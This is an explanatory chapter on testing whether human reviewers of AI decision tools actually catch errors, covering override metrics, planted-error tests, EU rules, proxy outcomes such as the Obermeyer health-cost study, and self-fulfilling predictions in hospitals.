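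## Human review and how to test whether it catches errors

Deployers who worry about over-trust usually put a person between the AI's output and the decision. How much protection this gives depends on how many of the AI's errors the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs she rejects, both of which a deployer can measure.

### Formal and effective oversight

A hospital has formal oversight if its procedures name someone who sees each alert and may reject it. The EDPS sets a higher standard. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" if that involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. The hospital can test for either only by comparing what happens with the reviewer and without her.

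Human review can improve a decision without improving the outcome for the person affected. A nurse may correctly override the software's mistaken "low risk" rating, but the patient may do no better if intensive care has no free bed. Testing whether reviewers catch errors therefore covers only part of what the EDPS means by effective oversight. The EDPS says it isn't interpreting the law, so its definitions aren't binding, but they are still useful because an organisation can fail to meet them.

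*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which people appear to be in control but have little real control left. It recommends checking the quality of reviewers' overrides, how often they escalate cases, and whether they were able to change the result.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, competence, time, authority and an employer who won't punish her for disagreeing with the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, pairs similar conditions with indicators that reveal failures. The table adapts the paper's indicators for the first three conditions and adds checks for the other two.

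| The reviewer needs | The deployer can check |
|---|---|
| Information | Whether the evidence and the system's uncertainty were on her screen when she decided |
| Competence | How many planted errors she catches when working without the AI |
| Time | Her typical review time, compared with the time a competent reviewer needs |
| Authority | Whether the decision changed when she rejected an output |
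| No penalty for disagreeing | Whether her targets or appraisals count overrides and slow reviews against her |

The consultancy BCG points out that even when a system gives a reviewer evidence, it usually gives only the evidence in favour of its answer. Its example is software that checks permit applications and reports that one is complete because both supporting documents are there. The reviewer would also need to know that one of the documents may have pages missing.

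A competent reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool that predicts severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they often had too little training to interpret its scores, and some followed the scores uncritically.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition for having enough review time as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total available time. Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 600 claims a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes, so the agency needs 200 hours of review. If five officials can each spend 30 hours on this, they have 150 hours, enough for 450 claims. Either the other 150 claims must wait, or every claim gets 15 minutes instead of 20. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices on the effect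 of shorter reviews. When examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Staff can have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS describes excessive workloads, a lack of guidance on when to do so, and local managers who discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands to repay money, staff were formally responsible for checking each debt, but managers' targets rewarded the number of notices sent, and many employees sent them without a proper review. *Data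 Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system carry "no career cost under a throughput metric".

A reviewer who is able to correct unfair decisions may still not want to. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer that wants reviewers to catch unfair decisions has to tell them that this is part of the job and act accordingly.

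### Green's case against relying on review

Meeting these conditions gives a reviewer a chance of catching errors, but Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that this is enough. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and 7 required human input to be "meaningful". He argues that they all assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's errors, and that they rarely cite evidence for this.

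Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people do not reliably catch algorithms' errors. Studies find that people who work with predictive algorithms tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

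If people can't oversee an algorithm effectively, he continues, requiring them to do so makes matters worse, because a nominal safeguard makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt and gives the agency's leaders and the vendor somebody to blame. When Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

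Green also finds a contradiction in how courts have reasoned about discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a risk score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

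Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show that people can oversee it and that decisions improve as a result. Developers would test this first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who will use the system. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body such as a city council would have to approve it. Some algorithms would fail at the first step, because Green thinks people should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy.

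The argument about who should carry the burden of proof seems right, because an agency that relies on reviewers to make a risky system safe is making a factual claim about them that it can test. Green's evidence is less conclusive about what people can do in general. He acknowledges that staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the AI at a task improved further with its help. Some of his examples also depend on what counts as a bad override. A judge who detains someone the tool would release may just be giving more weight to public safety, but it is much harder to defend judges who treat Black and white defendants differently when their scores are the same.

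Green doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised, and he accepts that research could improve human review. He gives the example of asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

### Dividing the work by what each does best

People and machines often behave differently together than they do alone. The person may slow the machine down and add her own bias, while the machine's pace leaves her no time to think about context. Many oversight rules instead assume that adding a person will combine the machine's speed and consistency with human flexibility and understanding of context. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which describe each working alone.

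The hospital could easily make this mistake. It assigns a nurse to review alerts because she knows her patients in a way that software can't. But if 40 alerts are waiting and she clears them from a desk, she sees only the readings that the software has already used, so the procedure prevents her from using that ability.

Crootof and colleagues draw their examples from older kinds of automation. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff took steps that left the reactor core without water. Their instruments wrongly showed that an open valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the flaw, so the pilots'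 training materials contained too little information. In both cases, people were present to handle the unexpected but lacked the information to do so.

Crootof and colleagues want regulators to state what a person involved in an automated decision is there to do, and then to regulate that person, the machine and the organisation around them as one system, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide.

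### Reasons to keep a reviewer

Crootof and colleagues note that, besides catching errors, a person may be there to keep the system running when something breaks, give reasons for a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. A family that loses its benefits may reasonably want to explain its situation to an official, even if the official doesn't make the decision more accurate. An accuracy test wouldn't measure the value of that conversation, but that value wouldn't justify telling the family that the official makes the decision safer.

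Having someone to hold responsible is a weaker reason for human review than it looks. A named official gives the affected person someone to complain to, but the official may have had no say in which system her employer bought or how many cases she had to clear. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats and recommends that, after a failure, an organisation ask why its procedures let the error through.

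A reviewer can also be worth keeping because they catch a few very serious errors. Suppose that doctors review the treatments a hospital's software suggests. If they wrongly reject a mild skin cream three times and correctly reject a dangerous drug three times, the number of mistakes stays the same but the patients are better off. A count of errors would not show this, so a deployer should also record how serious each error is.

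Finally, removing the reviewer removes a source of information. A person who looks at individual cases may notice that the software has started to flag everyone on one ward, perhaps because of a faulty monitor. But she will notice such a pattern only if she looks closely, so this reason for keeping a reviewer also depends on how well she does the work.

### Answering twice

To tell whether a reviewer agrees with an AI or merely defers to it, researchers ask her to answer first, then show her the AI's answer and let her answer again. They also need to know the right answer in each case, which is difficult when the only record available is a proxy for the outcome that matters.

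Suppose a reviewer does this for 200 yes/no cases.

| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Cases | What she does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | Keeps her answer | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 28 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | Holds firm in 15 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | | 163 |

She was right in 145 cases (72.5%) working alone, and the AI was right in 160 (80%). Together they were right in 163 (81.5%).

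Two rates describe how she used the advice. Both exclude cases where she and the AI agreed from the start, because those can't show whether the AI influenced her.

correct switching = cases in which she switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which she was wrong and the AI right = 28 ÷ 40 = 70%

correct holding = cases in which she kept her own right answer ÷ cases in which she was right and the AI wrong = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

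The research literature calls the switching rate relative AI reliance and the holding rate relative self-reliance. Neither is informative alone. A reviewer who always follows the AI scores 100% on switching and 0% on holding, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. A good reviewer scores highly on both, which requires telling right advice from wrong.

To outperform the AI, she has to hold firm in more of the cases it got wrong than she fails to switch in among those it got right. She held firm in 15 and failed to switch in 12, so she got 3 more cases right than the AI did. If she had switched in only 24 of the 40 cases where only the AI was right at first, she would have needed to hold firm in at least 17 of the 25 where only she was right. Even if she always knew when to follow the AI's advice, she would get only 185 of the 200 cases right, since neither she nor the AI had the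 right answer in the other 15.

A lead of 3 cases in 200 could easily be luck. With so few cases, her true rate of correct holding could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. The hospital would need many more cases, or several reviewers, to show that review improves on the software.

### Why an override rate says little

In the example, the reviewer's final answer differed from the AI's in 27 of 200 cases, an override rate of 13.5%. Fifteen of those overrides were right and 12 were wrong. A second reviewer could also override the AI 27 times but fix only 2 of its errors and spoil 25 of its correct answers, leaving 137 right, or 68.5%. That is worse than either the AI alone or the first reviewer working without it.

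Other common figures are also the same for these two reviewers. Both agree with the AI in 86.5% of cases. If they started with the same first answers, both also changed their minds 38 times. The first reviewer mostly changed from wrong to right, while the second mostly changed from right to wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) splits decisions into four groups, according to whether the reviewer followed the advice and whether the final answer was right. The first reviewer followed right advice in 148 of 200 cases and wrong advice in 25. She overrode the advice in the other 27, correctly in 15 ("corrective" overrides) and wrongly in 12 ("detrimental" ones), so she answered 163 cases correctly. A deployer that already records overrides only needs to add whether each one turned out to be right.

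Some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a warning sign. Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers rarely overrule the system. The EDPS reports with some concern that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As with the police in Durham, frequent agreement may only mean that the system is usually right, and a rule that penalises agreement could lead reviewers to reject a few outputs just to appear independent.

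An override rate is somewhat more useful when compared with the system's known error rate. BCG suggests this comparison. If tests lead an organisation to expect errors in 20% of outputs and reviewers flag only 5%, the reviewers are probably missing many. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further, arguing that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That is fair over a long period, but a careful reviewer who checks 50 outputs from a system that errs 1% of the time has a 61% chance of seeing no errors.

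The comparison can expose poor review, but a poor reviewer can also pass it. The AI in the example is wrong in 40 cases. A reviewer who rejected 40 outputs at random would match that number, but would fix only about 8 errors, overturn about 32 correct answers and end up with 68% of answers correct. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

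### Planting errors

Sometimes nobody learns the right answer for months, if ever. A deployer can still test its reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Airports do this with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable moments. The EDPS notes that screeners find out immediately whether they caught the item, so the test also trains them and helps keep them alert. BCG recommends a similar method for generative AI but cautions that too many planted errors waste reviewers' time and too few have little effect on them.

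A reviewer who sometimes misses errors can still get a perfect score on a test. Suppose the hospital plants 30 errors and a nurse catches them all. If she really missed 10% of such errors, her chance of catching all 30 would be about 4% (0.9^30). If she missed 5%, it would be 21%. The result is therefore good evidence that her miss rate is below roughly 10%, but not that it is below 5%. As a rule of thumb, if a reviewer catches all n planted errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that her true miss rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. To show with that confidence that she misses no more than 1% of errors, the hospital would need to plant about 300 and have her catch every one.

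Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones get through. If a nurse catches 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%, and finds 40 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 50 real errors and she missed about 10. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

An experiment on AI reviewers shows how much test results depend on which errors are planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the 7 they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a hospital that plants only false alerts would not learn whether its nurses notice a patient who should have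 triggered an alert and didn't.

Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. The test should therefore mix planted errors with correct outputs and count how many correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects. Litvak also doesn't know how closely his planted errors resemble those in real papers, and any deployer that invents its own errors will have the same problem. Deployers can reduce it by reusing mistakes the system has actually made.

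An airport can test its screeners with a fictional weapon without harming anyone, but an error planted in a current patient's record could cause harm. A hospital should therefore plant errors in past records, as it would when testing nurses for lost skills. The nurses will then know they are being tested, though, and will probably look harder than they would at the end of a night shift.

### What recent studies reveal about the measures

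Researchers don't yet agree on what to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Ten used an older approach, in which over-reliance means ending up with the AI's wrong answer for any reason. Another ten used correct switching and correct holding. The choice of measure can change the result a great deal. The AI in the example was wrong in 40 cases, and the first reviewer ended up with its wrong answer in 25 of them, so by the older approach she over-relied 62.5% of the time. But in 15 of those 25 cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. She started out right in the other 25 of the 40 cases and switched to the AI's wrong answer in 10 of them, or 40%. Anyone comparing over-reliance figures from two studies needs to know what each one divided by.

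Raees and Papangelis also found that surveys of how much people trust or understand a system don't reveal whether they rely on it appropriately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies that illustrate the problem. Participants checked the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. With the existing display, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new design, which spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A company that measured only its reviewers' speed and confidence would have considered the new design a success.

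A reviewer's scores also depend on the kind of errors the system makes. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's advice. Each person worked with two AI models. One had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, while the other had learned mostly from dengue cases and so diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each model was right exactly half the time.

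| | Balanced model | Model biased towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switching | 55% | 12% |
| Correct holding | 58% | 75% |

With the biased model, people kept their own right answers more often but also rejected nearly all of the AI's right answers. Von Felten and colleagues think that participants noticed the bias and stopped taking the AI's advice. They may be right, but the instructions had also told participants that dengue is very rare in Europe, so some of the apparent under-reliance could have been a sensible response to the base rate. In either case, the same people got very different scores with two systems of equal visible accuracy. A hospital that tests its nurses with one version of its software should test them again after an update that changes the errors the software makes.

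The study also raises a problem for the method of answering twice. As the trials went on, people who used the biased model became more likely to choose dengue even in their first answers, before they had seen the advice for that patient. A first answer is supposed to show what the reviewer would think without the AI, but after months of daily use it may no longer do so. A reviewer who had learned the AI's mistakes would look more independent than she is, because her first answer would already match the AI's. Occasionally comparing reviewers with people who haven't used the system would help detect this.

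Most of this research took place outside real workplaces. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise, and 7 used a simulated AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly describes the wider field as either largely conceptual or based on mostly artificial checking tasks. The measures are simple enough for a hospital or benefits agency to use, but the published scores are a poor guide to how its own staff will perform.

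*READY or Not* (2026) argues that companies deploying AI agents should measure the success rate of human review, or at least state openly what rate they assume. It reports the reliability, review effort and cost of the agent and its reviewers together, so the figures no longer apply if a company changes either the agent or the way people check it.

### What the rules require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green argues that an organisation can escape such a rule by having someone approve each output without really examining it.

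The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that a person will repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would claim not to have decided anything and the lender couldn't explain the score. The ruling was about the score, although BCG describes it as a finding that the lenders' own decisions were effectively automated. The Court didn't define "strongly", so evidence about how lenders use scores will matter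 in later cases.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires that oversight be capable of working. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time for reviews or protection from a manager who dislikes overrides, though "support" might cover both. They also set no minimum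 share of errors that reviewers must catch.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force that July (*National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The hospital's alert software would probably fall into the second group.

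AI developers impose their own conditions on customers. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as credit, employment, housing, insurance and medicine, and forbid giving tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, covers products that give consumers advice or decisions in fields such as law, health care and finance. A qualified professional must review the output before it is final, and the customer must disclose the use of AI. Google's December 2024 policy bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in similar fields unless a human supervises them.

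None of these policies requires evidence that the review works. A company could meet the requirement for human review by employing the second reviewer from the example, who fixes 2 of the AI's errors and adds 25 of her own.

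## Choosing which result to measure

Before a hospital can count how often a nurse correctly accepts or rejects an alert, someone has to decide what makes an alert right. It could be that the patient went to intensive care, or that an expert would have made the same call. A nurse can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so the choice affects whether the hospital thinks its software is working.

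### Four kinds of result

People use the word "results" for at least four different things.

| Kind of result | What it describes | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | How often the predictions are right | Deterioration follows 30% of alerts |
| Activity | How much work people do, and how fast | Nurses answer 1,350 alerts, typically within four minutes |
| Decision quality | Whether people chose well, given what they could know | A nurse examines a flagged patient and calls a doctor because his readings are bad |
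| Outcomes for affected people | What happens to them afterwards | The number of patients who die or can't go back to living at home |

Any of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose the hospital raises the software's cut-off, so that it flags 300 deteriorating patients and 300 stable ones. Half of the alerts are right, up from 30%, and overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 95%. But 200 deteriorating patients get no alert, twice as many as before. Similarly, if managers set a target of answering every alert within two minutes, nurses can meet it by silencing alerts from the desk, which improves the activity figures but makes the decisions worse.

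Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have had similar results in hospitals. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Doctors who received alerts more often consulted kidney specialists, recorded the condition and used dialysis. The injury was less likely to get worse, but patients were no less likely to die. The increase in dialysis is hard to interpret, because doctors may have reached more patients who needed it or treated some who would have recovered anyway.

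*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 studies, describes a trial in community mental health in which treatment delivery became more efficient but patients attended fewer appointments. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another review, concludes that these systems clearly change what clinicians do, but finds much less evidence that they change what happens to patients.

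### Proxies

Outcomes are often slow or expensive to record, and some are impossible to observe. Developers and deployers therefore use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give several examples in *Ground(less) Truth*. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its model predicts whether police will arrest him again. An employer wants to predict job performance and uses supervisors' reviews as the proxy. These proxies can be wrong in both directions. For example, police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones.

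The hospital's software also uses a proxy. Its developer may count a patient as having deteriorated if he dies or goes to intensive care, but admission to intensive care is partly a doctor's decision. If staff send a healthy man there because the software flagged him, the hospital's records will show a correct alert.

### Health costs in place of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the classic study of a bad proxy. It examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year.

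Working with a large academic hospital, the researchers obtained risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. Outsiders can rarely examine how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had its inputs, its target and the patients' later medical records.

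The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function among Black patients at a given score. To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

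The bias came from the algorithm's target, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions made them look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some Black patients to get care, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors may also have contributed to the gap.

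Cost was a defensible target, because sicker people usually cost more and the programmes were partly meant to save money. The whole industry used it. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so its evaluation could not have revealed the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target, and compared the highest-scoring 3% of patients under each model.

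| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, and that group still accounted for a large part of total spending. After the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

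The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so the doctors weren't responsible for all of this gap.

The better target is still a proxy, because a condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients saw doctors less often, the records would understate their illnesses, and the true gap could be larger than the one the study found. The study also shows that a new target would select sicker patients, but it didn't measure how much healthier the programme would have made them.

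### When a reviewer disagrees with a bad proxy

A poor proxy can also make a good reviewer look bad. Researchers who measure under-reliance usually judge whether the AI was right by the outcome it was built to predict. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) point out in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that the reviewer may have a different goal. For example, tools that predict rearrest often rate young defendants as high-risk, since young people are rearrested more often. Judges sometimes override these ratings because they consider young people less culpable.

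Suppose a judge releases 20 young defendants whom a tool rated high-risk, and police later rearrest 12 of them, 9 for minor offences such as shoplifting and 3 for violence. If the measure is any rearrest, 12 of her overrides were wrong, but only 3 were wrong if the court mainly wants to prevent violence. A court that used the first measure might train her to override the tool less often, and so make her worse at what it wants her to do.

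Guerdan and colleagues find the same difficulty in Allegheny County's child welfare tool, which predicts whether a child will be in foster care within two years. Social workers have said they override it partly because they are trying to judge whether the child is in danger now.

This argument could also excuse bad overrides, because a reviewer can always claim to have weighed something the tool leaves out. An organisation can limit this by stating in advance which considerations justify an override and asking reviewers to record the one they used.

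### Asking for the ground truth

Developers train and test a model against a set of answers they call its "ground truth". Somebody has to produce these answers, often by asking experts for their opinions, although the name suggests established fact. For *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent 11 months observing managers at a healthcare organisation as they tried five AI tools. All five came with impressive performance figures, but several did extremely poorly in the organisation's own tests.

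One tool used a single mammogram to classify a case as likely cancer or likely benign. In the developer's tests it had outperformed every expert, a result that made headlines. The managers then discovered that the "correct" answers came from a panel of radiologists who had also seen only the one image. Radiologists normally confirm a diagnosis of breast cancer with a biopsy. Without one, they compare several images over time, examine the patient and consider her age and family history. The tool's high score meant that it agreed with the panel, which is weak evidence that it could find cancer. The managers decided to work with their own data scientists on a new tool with better labels.

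Biopsy results are better labels, but most patients never have a biopsy, and doctors order one mainly when they already suspect cancer. A developer who used only biopsy results would have reliable labels, but only for an unusual group of patients.

Lebovitz and colleagues recommend asking the vendor where the labels came from and comparing them with the best standard experts in the field use for their own decisions. They treat a vendor's reluctance to discuss this as a serious warning. The question is just as useful outside medicine. In hiring, for example, the label "good candidate" may mean someone who passed every interview, when the employer wants someone who will still be doing the job well in three years.

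### Predictions that change what they predict

Even an accurate record can mislead once people start acting on the predictions. A hospital sends alerts so that staff can prevent what the software predicts, and if they succeed, the alerts will look wrong. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because they don't affect the rain.

In the hospital example, 400 of the 1,350 alerts concern patients who would deteriorate without treatment. Suppose nurses and doctors act on the alerts and prevent half of these deteriorations. Only 200 flagged patients deteriorate, so the recorded share of correct alerts falls from about 30% to about 15%, although the software is as good as before and 200 people are better off. The same fall could also occur if the software got worse.

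| | No one acts on the alerts | Treatment prevents half | The software gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 200 + 200 = 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded share of correct alerts | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| All patients who deteriorate | 500 | 300 | 500 |

Only the last row distinguishes success from failure, and it describes patients rather than predictions. The hospital would still need to know how many patients would have deteriorated without the alerts.

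Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that clinicians may lose trust in a model that looks inaccurate and stop using it, even though it prevents harm. Retraining the model on the new records could also teach it that patients with the warning signs usually recover, so that it stops flagging them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often staff follow the model's recommendations. If staff nearly always follow them and the model's accuracy seems to fall, the model may be working well.

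The reverse is more dangerous, because a prediction can cause harm and look accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, so the centre uses a model to reserve it for those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the people it would have helped.

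To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those whose tumours grow fast.

| | Slow-growing tumour: alive after 6 months | Fast-growing tumour: alive after 6 months | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| The centre treats only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

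Under the new policy, twenty more people die within six months, and the model predicts survival more accurately. A centre that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the policy was a success.

A rise in a model's accuracy can mean that it helped or harmed patients, depending on whom doctors treated before they used it and whom they treat now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If doctors treated no one and now treat those at high risk, a fall in accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, means that the model helped. If they treated everyone and now treat only those with a good outlook, a rise means that it did harm. Real hospitals seldom fit these assumptions, so the rule is more useful as a warning than as a test of whether a model helped.

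The paper's second result is about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the predicted outcome occurs in 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk. In the same simple case, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people whom the treatment didn't affect. Yet in the paper's 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues note that US and European medicines regulators recommend monitoring that focuses mostly on predictive performance.

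Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed, only to those with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so he doesn't get the machine, and he dies. After several years of such deaths, the developer retrains the model, which now gives patients like him a 0% chance. Some of these patients would have died even with treatment, but no one can tell from the records which ones. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though that leaves less data to learn from.

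### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Seven in ten of the hospital's alerts are false, so a nurse who ignores an alert without looking at the patient will usually do no harm. Another nurse may examine a patient carefully and find nothing wrong, and the patient may still collapse an hour later. If the hospital judged each nurse by what happened to one patient, it would often praise the careless nurse and blame the careful one.

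Helzner's *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the same problem in insurance. Staff have to decide whether a new claim needs a specialist before they know how expensive it will become. If the insurer later labels each decision by how the claim turned out, the labels reflect luck as well as good judgment. An AI tested against those labels will be penalized for reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

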